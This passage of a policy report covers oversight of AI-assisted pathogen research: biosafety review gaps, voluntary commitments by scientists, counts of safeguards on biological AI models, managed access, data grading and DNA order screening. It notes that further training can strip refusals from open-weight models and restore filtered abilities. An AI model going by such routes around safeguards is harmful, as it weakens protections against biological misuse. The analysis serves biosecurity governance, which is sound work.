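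The biosafety committee would not review the predictions. NIH's current rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft policy would extend them to unmodified human pathogens, toxins and prions (NIH, 2026), but it would still cover only laboratory work.

AI can therefore move the decisive step to a stage that nobody oversees. In the H5N1 work, the sensitive information came from ferret experiments, which need animals, sealed rooms and staff. In the vaccine project, it is a ranked list of mutations, which the team has as soon as the tool finishes running and which nobody else needs to know about. If someone posts the list online, a laboratory without federal money could make the variants, and the 2026 policy would encourage, but not require, that laboratory to review the work.

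The list is only a prediction, and someone would have to make the variants to test it. That gives committees another chance to intervene, if the institution where the work is done has one.

After approving a funded high-risk project, the university committee has to check it only once a year. If an AI agent chose each new batch of variants and a robot made them, the experiments could become very different from the approved plan between checks. Researchers must halt the work immediately and report it within 24 hours if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, but they can do this only if they notice the change.

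A small addition to the grant form would close part of the gap. Teams that plan to predict immune escape or easier spread in a human pathogen could state who will see the results, whether they will publish them, and what they will do if a result is alarming. The university committee could read the answers before the tool runs, without reviewing every calculation.

### The same project in China and Australia

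China's Measures for the Ethical Review of Science and Technology, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, whether or not their research is funded by government grants. An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive ethical questions. The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. For some activities, such as creating new species that could greatly affect human health or the environment, outside experts must repeat the review.

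A Chinese committee is more likely than an American one to see the vaccine project before the computing starts. China's measures also cover research without people or animals that may pose ethical risks to health or the environment, and a list of escape mutations arguably poses such risks. But the measures do not include biological design tools among the AI systems that need a second review by outside experts, which are those that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous ones that make decisions where safety is at stake.

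The organisation that wants to do the research also carries out the first review itself, so the review depends on the paperwork being genuine. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, had forged his ethics approval.

Australia relied even more on its institutions, at least when Smith and Kamradt-Scott wrote in 2014. Its main medical research funder planned to leave dual-use questions to researchers and their employers, under a national code of conduct. Institutions could choose whether to set up review bodies. Smith and Kamradt-Scott expected this approach to be burdensome and hard to enforce, and wanted the funder to review the research it paid for. They thought that would be easier than in the United States, because fewer organisations fund research in Australia.

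Australia also had an export law that could make publishing listed technology an offence. Such a law can cover computer files, which are hard to cover through grant review, but it can also make ordinary scientific publishing legally risky. The Australian government had already proposed limiting the publication offence to military goods.

### WHO's guidance for states and institutions

WHO took up dual-use research again on 13 September 2022, when it launched a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. *Public health round-up* (2022), a news column in WHO's bulletin, calls it the first global technical and normative framework of its kind. The framework covers laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the oversight of dual-use research.

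Under the framework, governments should assess the risks in their own countries, decide which authorities are responsible, and adopt suitable laws or guidance. Institutions should identify risks before a project starts and keep checking for them as it proceeds. They should also train their staff and make it safe for them to raise concerns. Funders and publishers also have tasks, so that a risk missed at one stage may still be caught at another.

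The framework is not binding, and WHO does not inspect laboratories to see whether they follow it. National governments remain in charge, as they were under WHO's 2010 guidance, which Smith and Kamradt-Scott call "anodyne". The framework is probably most useful to a country that would otherwise have to invent its own system. It would do less to settle another dispute like the one over H5N1, because governments could apply the same advice and still disagree about whether to publish.

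For the vaccine project, a country following the framework would need to decide who is responsible for dangerous predictions as well as dangerous organisms.

### What virologists think about reviewing computer work

Walsh and Gronvall, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, asked virologists about this between May and July 2024. They contacted 84 people, most of them found through publications on virology policy, and interviewed 21 for about 45 minutes each. They excluded one interview, with an epidemiologist who had little laboratory experience. The remaining 20 interviewees came from 17 American institutions, and 19 of them were academic virologists.

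Almost all of them rejected a fixed list of experiments that nobody should run on a computer. Some argued that the real danger is in laboratory work, which safety rules already cover. A few thought that researchers working on certain pathogens should expect no privacy, or that some computations should be run only in a controlled setting with restricted access. Several doubted that AI could design a pathogen worse than natural ones.

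Most of the virologists said they would want laboratory evidence before they believed that a model could design a new pathogen, and nobody suggested that computer results alone would be enough. To get that evidence, someone would have to make the organisms, which is the step a review committee wants to control. The virologists saw significant risk and little benefit in making a suspected new pathogen just to test a tool, so a committee will usually have to decide without proof of how dangerous a model's predictions are.

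They also found the term "novel pathogen" too vague. It could mean a slightly changed variant of a known virus or something with a function nobody has seen before. The 2024 policy used similar wording for the computational work it encouraged universities to oversee, so two committees could have interpreted that wording quite differently.

The study is good evidence of what practising virologists find unclear, but weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Most interviewees did not use AI routinely, very few knew the policy debate well, and many expected their opinions to change. The interviews also took place more than a year before the announcement of the AI-generated bacteriophages. That announcement weakens the doubt that AI can design viruses at all, but supports the demand for laboratory evidence.

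In November 2026, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research of concern should account for risks from recent technology, including AI. They also want policymakers to acknowledge the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

To act on the proposal, a government could keep the existing list of harmful outcomes and apply it to predictions as well as organisms. The vaccine team would then need a review of its escape predictions, but a team using AI to find a virus's weak points for a drug would not. This would be better than requiring review whenever AI is used, which would cover even a student who asks a chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet. It would also better fit Norman and Bailey's concern for useful virology, though reviewers would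 still have to judge untested predictions.

### The cost of wider review

Virologists and universities have long complained that broad rules cover too much research. According to Walsh and Gronvall, when the NSABB proposed wider federal review in 2023, many virologists said it would cover vaccine development and other work whose benefits far outweigh its risks. COGR, an association of American research universities, objected that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments under review and places heavy new burdens on researchers and committees.

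The 2026 policy has met similar criticism. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

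The American pause shows how long oversight can delay research. Projects that NIH flagged under its notices of May and June 2025 were still on hold in late November 2026, about a year and a half later. Few laboratories can keep a trained team together that long without the work they hired it for. But most of this delay occurred because the government was slow to write its rules. A functioning review body that met its 90-day target would delay a project much less, and the policy allows 30-day reviews in emergencies or for reasons of national security.

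Supporters of review can reply that the triggers need not be broad, and older American figures support this. Smith and Kamradt-Scott cite a count from about 2013, when NIH funded more than 50,000 projects a year. Fewer than 800 involved agents covered by the rules of the time, and reviewers classed only ten as dual-use research of concern.

Those rules applied to just 15 agents, however. A short list is easy to use, but it misses anything new, and design tools may make new agents more common. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky pathogen research, welcomes the 2026 policy partly for its treatment of grey areas, since no set of lists can cover everything the life sciences will produce. But this flexibility also creates uncertainty for scientists. A researcher who could lose federal funding for up to five years for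 failing to recognise a problem has good reason to report too much, and committees could then spend their time on harmless projects.

Clear exclusions would help. The 2026 policy already leaves out results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Texas Tech University gave its researchers more concrete examples under the 2024 policy. These appear to exempt testing antiviral drugs against circulating human viruses, as long as nobody expects a resistant strain with pandemic potential. Agencies could publish a similar list for computing, covering routine uses such as predicting the shape of a human protein, sorting microscope images or writing code.

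Committees could review the remaining computer work only when a team trains or adapts a tool to predict how a human pathogen might spread better or escape immunity, and again before the team releases the tool or its most sensitive results. Committees would have few projects to review, and the vaccine team could keep computing between the two reviews. This rule would not cover people working alone with open-weight models or, unless Congress acted, companies that take no federal money. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the White House acknowledges that it cannot stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States without new legislation.

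## Voluntary commitments by scientists, companies and funders

Scientists and companies can promise to limit risky computer work without waiting for legislation, but their promises may not change much if breaking them has no consequences.

Scientists who break a public promise may lose the respect of their colleagues, and this pressure is strongest in a small field where people know one another's research. Funders and journals can add to the pressure by making grants and publication conditional on keeping the promise. If a government later writes the same standard into law, many of the people it covers will already be following it.

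### The Asilomar precedent

Advocates of self-regulation often cite the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The request had no legal force, but researchers largely respected it. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume.

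They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, would have to wait. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for every laboratory there, including private ones.

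Within three years, the scientists' promise had become a grant condition and then, in one city, a law. But the scientists had given up very little, since their pause lasted about seven months and most of the work then continued.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference also left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The scientists there were worried about accidents, although the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only a month later. Their main remedy, containment, does not work for an open-weight AI model that anyone can copy. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1975, and most of those depended on public grants. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*).

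### What protein designers promised in 2024

Scientists who use AI to design proteins have come closest to repeating Asilomar. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety that led to a set of commitments. The organisers announced them in Boston on 8 March 2024 with more than 90 signatories, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024).

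By 24 April 2025 the list had 186 names, including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker and researchers at several Chinese universities. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories. Two people from the company were on the list by 2025. Everyone signed as an individual. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* notes that a signature does not imply support from the signatory's institution.

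*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten promises. The most specific is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to the industry's standard. A funder could check this from an invoice. Signatories also promise to evaluate their software for risks, report concerning research practices, and review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings. Other promises, such as doing research "for the benefit of society", are too broad to check.

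Signatories agree to make their models open by default. Suggested ways to keep the promise on software include testing a tool before release and limiting its release if it has a "meaningful" risk that the developer cannot resolve. The developer decides which risks are meaningful, and signatories may carry out the commitments as they see fit. They do not have to report what they have done, and no outsider reviews it. If a developer released an untested tool, it would be hard to show a breach, because the developer could claim to have judged the risk trivial.

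DNA suppliers have set themselves a somewhat stricter rule than protein designers, who have no entry test. Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and a company must show that it can screen orders before it joins. It need not pass another test afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the American research consortium EBRC, so the check is still weak.

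### Three appeals to governments

The later texts mostly contain advice to other people. In July 2025 NTI's AIxBio Global Forum issued a statement on AI and the life sciences. The version in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* has 43 signatories, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and an employee of Anthropic. They warn that, without sufficient guardrails, AI could within a few years make it possible to design pathogens worse than natural ones.

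The signatories then call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". The signatories make no promises about their own work, so there are no commitments for anyone to check. The statement may still help by showing officials in several countries that experts from China, India, Nigeria and the United States agree about the danger.

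INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025) is far more detailed. INHR, which is based in Geneva and the United States, drew up the 20 recommendations from a dialogue, mainly about military AI, among Chinese, American and other experts. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including INHR itself, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India.

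INHR recommends that governments require regular safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks and build their own capacity to test models. It says testers should not make a dangerous organism just to prove that a model can design one, and could use safe substitute experiments instead. This partly answers the virologists who told Walsh and Gronvall that they would want laboratory evidence. On many of the harder questions, INHR only asks governments to "consider" acting, and it proposes no way to monitor whether they follow its advice.

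The London statement of April 2026 has the strongest wording on models. Participants in the fifth International Dialogues on AI Safety signed it when they met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin started the dialogues in 2023 to bring together scientists from China and the West. Tsinghua AIR, the Tsinghua University institute that Zhang founded, reproduces the full text on its page *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

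The signatories want access to dangerous biological abilities and datasets limited to "validated users", such as researchers at vetted institutions, until other defences improve. They say developers of leading open-weight models should remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data, but admit that this filtering is not a lasting solution on its own. They also propose levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, under which public authorities would get early access to test the riskiest models.

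The signatories demand more on cyberattacks than on biology. For cyberattacks, they want governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, set out in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The biology section has no equivalent, perhaps because the signatories expect serious biological misuse to come later than serious cyberattacks. But they argue for delaying open-weight models on the grounds that nobody can undo a release, which is just as true in biology.

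### Where the texts differ on limits to models

| Text | Open release | Access to dangerous abilities | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design commitments, March 2024 | The starting point | Developers limit release if they find a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve | The developer |
| AIxBio Global Forum statement, July 2025 | No position | A general call for guardrails | Not specified |
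| INHR recommendations, December 2025 | Governments should consider when to limit it, for example for models trained on much sensitive biological data | Governments should consider limits on weights, code and training data | Developers, under government requirements, and governments |
| London statement, April 2026 | Developers should filter the training data first | Only validated users, until other defences improve | Developers, and public authorities with early access |

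All four groups expect large benefits from AI in biology and accept that some models need safeguards. Every group except the signatories of the 2025 statement also calls for screening of synthetic DNA. The groups differ on who should decide whether a model is too dangerous to share. The protein designers leave this to the developer, while the London signatories do not want developers to decide alone.

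Some of the same people and organisations were involved in more than one of the four texts, so the texts are not independent opinions. Bengio and Yao signed the 2025 statement and helped found the London dialogue, and the Harvard geneticist George Church signed both the 2025 statement and the protein-design commitments. Concordia AI, Sentinel Bio, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Tianjin centre endorsed INHR's recommendations, and people from each had signed the 2025 statement. The agreement between American and Chinese experts is real, but it comes partly from a small group of people who meet often.

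### The figure of under 3%

Campaigners for safeguards often cite the figure that less than 3% of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page gives this figure without a source or a date. It almost certainly comes from *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* by Villalobos and Atanasov, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025.

Villalobos and Atanasov gathered information on more than 360 models, prioritizing recent ones that were especially capable, large or scientifically important. They counted several measures as safeguards: filtering the training data, evaluating risks, making the model refuse some requests and controlling access. Fewer than 3% of the models had any of these, though the most capable ones, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

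The sample was neither random nor complete. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* counts 368 models as of 1 June 2025 and warns that some important ones are probably missing. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gives a similar result, 3% of 375 tools. The two samples are so close in size that they may be the same data, so the second figure should not count as independent confirmation.

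Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* provided a larger count in 2026. Researchers searched about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had documented safeguards. The share was 95% among leading general-purpose models and 1.4%, or roughly 17 models, among the rest.

The change from under 3% to 3.2% is not evidence of progress, because in the later study Epoch AI counted risk evaluations separately from safeguards and deliberately included the leading chatbot models. For biological design tools, 1.4% is the more relevant number.

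The true share may be somewhat higher than that number. AI software alone extracted the details of 1,124 of the models, and staff then checked every entry that listed a safeguard. They would have caught a safeguard that did not exist, but could have missed one that the software had overlooked or the developer had not documented. Epoch also did not test whether the safeguards work, and it warns that people can easily remove some of them.

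A more serious problem is that many of these models may need no safeguards. Nearly half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, often as medicines, and a tool that predicts whether a drug will attach to a human protein may add little to anyone's ability to cause harm. It would be much more informative to know what share of the models that could help someone enhance a pathogen have safeguards, but neither count includes this figure. Because Sentinel Bio funded both counts and also endorsed INHR's call for tighter rules, it would be useful for outside researchers to check the data on safeguards, which they can request from Epoch.

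### Whether signatories kept their promises

Epoch's 2026 count is also a rough test of the protein-design commitments, because it covers models released about six months or more after the commitments launched. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were leading general-purpose models, leaving about a dozen others. That number would probably be much larger if the promise to evaluate software had spread through the field.

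The count does not show that any particular signatory broke a promise, because it does not separate signatories' models from other people's and a developer may assess a tool without publishing the result. Some signatories' employers did take precautions. The Arc Institute, where Patrick Hsu works, assessed its genome model Evo 2 before release and left certain viral sequences out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale, which employed Neil Thomas, filtered the data for the open-weight version of its protein model ESM3. Both organisations might have taken these steps even if Hsu and Thomas had not signed.

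Signatories have a clearer record on promises to meet and consult. In January 2025 about 40 people met in person in Washington for a workshop on putting the commitments into practice, which Rosetta Commons, a network of protein-software developers, helped to host (Rosetta Commons, 2025). The network also surveyed its members and held discussions at two conferences before answering a US government request for information on AI models in chemistry and biology (Rosetta Commons, 2025). But these promises were easy to keep. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), the workshop's report, recommends further actions for scientists, policymakers and funders but does not audit earlier ones.

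Nobody appears to have published a check of whether the 186 signatories test their tools before release or buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. The organisers could ask them about both every year and publish the answers by name, which would give those who had done nothing a reason to act or withdraw. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, already provides part of the groundwork. It collects the exact wording developers use to describe their safeguards, so that others can compare and borrow it.

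The large AI companies that develop leading models have also voluntarily committed to researching, implementing and sharing safeguards against misuse, according to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The 95% figure is consistent with that commitment, but it doesn't measure how good the safeguards are.

The difference from academic biology probably comes more from resources than from sincerity. A large company can pay a safety team, and it usually runs its model on its own servers, where it can block a request. A university group may be four people who publish their code with a paper and move on to the next project. Universities built the great majority of the models in Epoch's 2026 count, and most of their developers never signed the commitments.

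### Whose work the promises limit

Protein designers have an interest in rules that do not restrict their software. Their commitments treat the manufacture of synthetic DNA as a key checkpoint, where suppliers do most of the checking. The designers also insist that nobody should use safety risks as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". Yann LeCun, an AI scientist then at Meta who is listed as a supporter of the commitments, said more bluntly that he wanted to regulate the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself", according to DailyAI.

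*Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*, a friendly piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concedes part of the criticism by describing the commitments as long on principles and relatively short on concrete actions. It also says they may "forestall onerous regulations", which it appears to consider a benefit but a critic would consider a drawback.

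There is a good argument for focusing on DNA synthesis, whoever does it. Ian Haydon of the Institute for Protein Design points out in Hunter (2024), *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, that a molecule designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Limits on design tools would also affect many more legitimate users. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) lists vaccines, agriculture and precision medicine among the fields that depend on these tools.

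But Nicole Wheeler, who develops screening software, told Hunter that a state can make its own DNA without going to a supplier that screens. She thought controlled and monitored access to design tools would be more likely than screening to deter a state. This matters for a ban on biological weapons because states have run the largest programmes. It would also be better if someone other than the developer made the final decision on releasing a dangerous tool, since the developer gains from publishing.

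The later texts have nearly the opposite weakness, because many of the people behind them would not be restricted by the rules they recommend, which makes the rules easier to recommend. No leading AI developer endorsed INHR's document, and only one of the 43 signatories of the 2025 statement is listed as working for one. A text signed by both the developers and their critics would carry more weight, though its rules would probably be weaker.

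Defenders can reply that scientists are acting where governments have been unable to act. BWC parties have been negotiating over a purely advisory scientific body since 2023, while the protein designers published their text five months after their first meeting. INHR won support from institutions in the United States, China and Russia while those countries' diplomats were still arguing in Geneva. St Petersburg State University cannot commit the Russian government, but its endorsement makes the recommendations harder to dismiss as a Western project.

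This is a good reason to sign such texts, but not to postpone legislation. Some who made voluntary promises now want binding rules. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* supports screening and recording all synthesised DNA. The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by GEN in June 2026, asks Congress to require checks that many large suppliers already carry out. A company that pays for checks can lose customers to one that skips them, and INHR recommends that governments consider mandates where competition has this effect.

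### Conditions set by funders and journals

Funders could partly enforce the promises without a new law, as NIH did after Asilomar. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) contains five pledges for organisations that fund biological research. Signatories promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before making a grant and to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. They also agree to write a plan for doing this, put a person or team in charge, and share their methods with other funders.

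A private foundation that has joined the compact might receive an application to build a tool that predicts how influenza viruses escape vaccines. The US government's 2026 policy would not require a review, but the foundation could still ask whether the applicants plan to publish the model's weights, and could make the grant conditional on an independent test before release. It could also withhold the last payment until it had seen the test result, which most scientists would probably take more seriously than having signed a statement online.

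The compact, however, lets each funder design its own plan, so one might commission an expert review while another adds a single question to a form. A group that disliked the stricter terms could apply elsewhere. When NTI issued the 2025 statement, it recommended that government and private funders work with the compact (*International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*). If most large funders in a field used the same conditions, applicants would have less opportunity to seek out looser terms.

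Journals could apply similar pressure at a later stage. The protein-design commitments suggest that signatories could support making DNA screening a condition of publication. Editors could also ask for a risk assessment with every paper that introduces a tool for predicting the properties of human pathogens. But many biologists post their papers and code online before a journal reviews them.

Companies that neither apply for grants nor publish papers would be harder to reach. American rules tied to federal funding apply mainly to universities. Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Hunter that universities were probably not the source of most of the risk. Investors might reach some of these companies. INHR wants governments to encourage investors to provide AI start-ups with training in biosecurity and safeguards as a condition of funding.

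Most of these conditions have to take effect before a model is released, because a funder that learns afterwards that a group has published dangerous weights can refuse its next grant but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

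## Controlling access to models, data and synthetic DNA

Checks on the supply of things researchers need can reach anyone who asks for them, including a company that publishes nothing and takes no grants, whereas a funder's conditions reach only its applicants. The main candidates for such checks are AI models, datasets and made-to-order DNA. Suppliers usually have to do the checking, so how well it works depends a great deal on who they are and what their governments expect of them.

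| What the researcher wants | Who checks | When | Against what standard | What crosses borders unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A design tool on the developer's servers | The developer | Before opening an account, and at each request | The developer's own rules | Results that an approved user passes on |
| An open-weight model | The developer, if anyone | Only before publication | The developer's own rules | The model and every altered copy |
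| Data on pathogens | A few databases | Before download | The database's terms, with no agreed grades of sensitivity | Most public data |
| Synthetic DNA | The supplier | Before making or shipping the order | National rules, an international standard or an industry protocol | Orders from suppliers that do not screen |

### Managed access to design tools

Managed access is simplest when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. People apply for an account, the developer checks them, and those who pass can send requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. The developer can apply stricter checks to more sensitive tools. For a tool that predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins, it might ask only for an email address. For one that predicts which mutations let influenza escape a vaccine, it might confirm the applicant's identity and employer, ask what the work is for, and telephone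 the biosafety officer at the applicant's university.

Google DeepMind has restricted access more loosely. When it released the code of AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, it gave the trained parameters only to academic researchers who asked for them. Those researchers could still copy the parameters. The rule excluded commercial users, so it probably had as much to do with business as with safety.

Developers can verify an applicant's identity more reliably than their purpose. They can find out that an applicant works at a national virology institute, but not whether the institute also has a secret military project. The people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and some of them might have passed a check of training and employment if they had lived in a country the company serves. Managed access should therefore stop amateurs more reliably than state laboratories. It still gives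 the developer a record of each user's requests, which is useful against states too.

Checks based on employment also favour people at large, well-known institutes. A virologist at a small university in a poor country may have equally good reasons to use the tool but fewer documents to prove it. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal. But most design tools come from small university groups that have nobody to read applications. A funder could pay one organisation to vet users for all these groups, so a researcher would apply only once.

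In autumn 2024, NTI convened two working groups with more than 50 experts in total. According to Nikki Teran, writing for NTI, the group on design tools discussed screening both what users enter and what the tools produce. Its members also heard about a project on standards for recording how someone used a tool. A DNA supplier that later received an order for a design made with the tool could check the record for evidence of the user's purpose.

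Developers need to evaluate what a model can do before they can sensibly decide how strictly to vet its users, but current practice does not seem to follow this order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that examined 57 leading biological tools in detail. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The exact figure means little because it rests on only part of a small sample. More importantly, the analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. Developers apparently choose how to release their tools for other reasons, such as scientific custom.

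An evaluation would also have to cover abilities the tool may gain after release, when users connect it to an AI agent or train it further. There is no common standard for testing this, so a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish may resemble one that another company has already released with hardly any testing.

### Grading pathogen data

Some biosecurity researchers want to control access to the most sensitive biological data before anyone trains a design tool on them. They propose grading data on a scale modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which rise from level 1 for harmless microbes to level 4 for germs such as Ebola virus. Most data would be in the lowest grade and open to everyone. Scientists would have to apply to use the few datasets in the highest grades, such as measurements of how changes to a human virus affect its spread.

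NIH already controls access to human genetic data to protect the privacy of the people who gave samples. A researcher applies through an institution, and a committee decides whether the proposed use fits the terms of the original consent. GISAID, a database laboratories use to share influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and accept conditions. These requirements are mainly meant to protect the scientists who contribute data, but they show that thousands of virologists will tolerate having to register.

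Researchers would have to grade a dataset before depositing it, because copies spread quickly afterwards. They know the data best but want to publish, so their funder or a university committee would need to confirm the grade. The grade would also have to apply internationally, because the main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their records every day, and a restriction at one would achieve little if the other two did not apply it. Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, so grading would mostly protect future results.

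Developers can leave sensitive data out of training on their own initiative, as the Arc Institute did with its genome model Evo 2. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the open model further and restored a modest ability in the area the filter was meant to cover, and conclude that filtering alone is not enough. This also supports grading, since a filter is harder to undo if the missing data are hard to get.

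The strongest objection to restricting data is that it could slow the response to an outbreak. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine designers elsewhere began work within days. A committee that held back such a genome for a month could do far more harm than an open database. A workable scheme would exempt the sequences that doctors need for tests and vaccines, and restrict only detailed experimental results that few people outside a specialty use.

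### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the original file, but not the copies on other people's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove a model's built-in refusals by training it further, at little cost. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for a harmless task, and standard tests may not detect the change. Licences do little to prevent misuse. The paper cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

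Any rule on access to an open-weight model has to take effect before the model is published. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can block the requests the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people. Open release also weakens the rules for other models, because vetting the users of one tool achieves little if they can download another that is just as good.

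There are still good reasons to publish weights. Scientists can inspect an open model, adapt it to a neglected disease, and run it on patient data without sending the data to a company abroad. They can also use it in countries that the large AI companies do not serve. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models. They rely partly on an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, which is only a loose guide to the value of a protein model.

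People who want to restrict release can argue that a developer who withholds a safe model can publish it later, but cannot recall a dangerous model once it is published. This argument is persuasive for the few tools that might help someone enhance a pathogen. It is much weaker for the many tools that could hardly help anyone cause harm, because withholding them for a year delays their benefits and probably prevents no harm.

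Restricting access to models may also only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to narrow. A year's delay is much more valuable if governments use it to strengthen other defences.

Özcan and colleagues propose a scale of openness, in which developers release more of a model as they show that they can control its risks. It is hard to decide what would count as showing this, because even a test that finds no dangerous ability cannot prove that no user will ever bring one out. Requiring proof of safety would in practice forbid most releases. A fairer standard would require that a competent outside team had tried and failed to obtain the dangerous ability, including by training the model further.

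Governments have taken different positions on open weights. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its accompanying voluntary code recommends safety measures before release, whether or not developers publish the weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply to open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In mid-2025, when Özcan and colleagues wrote, the United States had no binding rules on open weights, and a White House adviser wanted the country to lead in developing open-weight models. They expected Britain to introduce an AI bill that year, but the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on the most advanced models. All these policies are aimed mainly at general-purpose models, so a small biological design tool could fall outside them.

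In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that the United States and China should develop shared norms on open biological models because neither can contain the danger alone. He also wants American intelligence agencies to watch online forums for work on harmful models and to stay willing to exchange information with China. Such monitoring might catch a careless group, but Goldsmith acknowledges that many contributors to open-source projects use pseudonyms. The agencies would also have to find a few suspicious exchanges among a large number of ordinary scientific ones.

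### How a supplier screens an order for DNA

Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous project even if nobody checked the model or the data. Screening DNA orders is an older idea than today's AI. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and companies began using screening software a few years later, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

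Suppose a vaccine team orders the gene for a surface protein of a dangerous coronavirus. The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A sequence that matches one of them closely enough is called a sequence of concern. According to guidance from Rutgers University, a match did not count under the 2024 US framework if the same sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. Related microbes share many ordinary genes, so without this exception the software would flag much harmless work.

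The supplier also confirms that the customer exists, works where he or she claims to work, and could plausibly need the material. The buyer may not be the person who uses the DNA, so ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department, recommends verifying every recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records when they pass the material on.

A match leads to further questions, not automatic refusal, since vaccine researchers have to work with pieces of dangerous viruses. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how a supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The vaccine team could probably satisfy a supplier by showing its grant and its biosafety committee's approval.

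If a customer's answers are unconvincing, the supplier can refuse the order. It should then report the attempt to the authorities, because other suppliers may not know about the refusal. The police can also examine evidence that a company cannot see, such as the customer's criminal record or earlier reports about the same laboratory.

Research has found gaps in screening for AI-designed sequences, and patches have followed.

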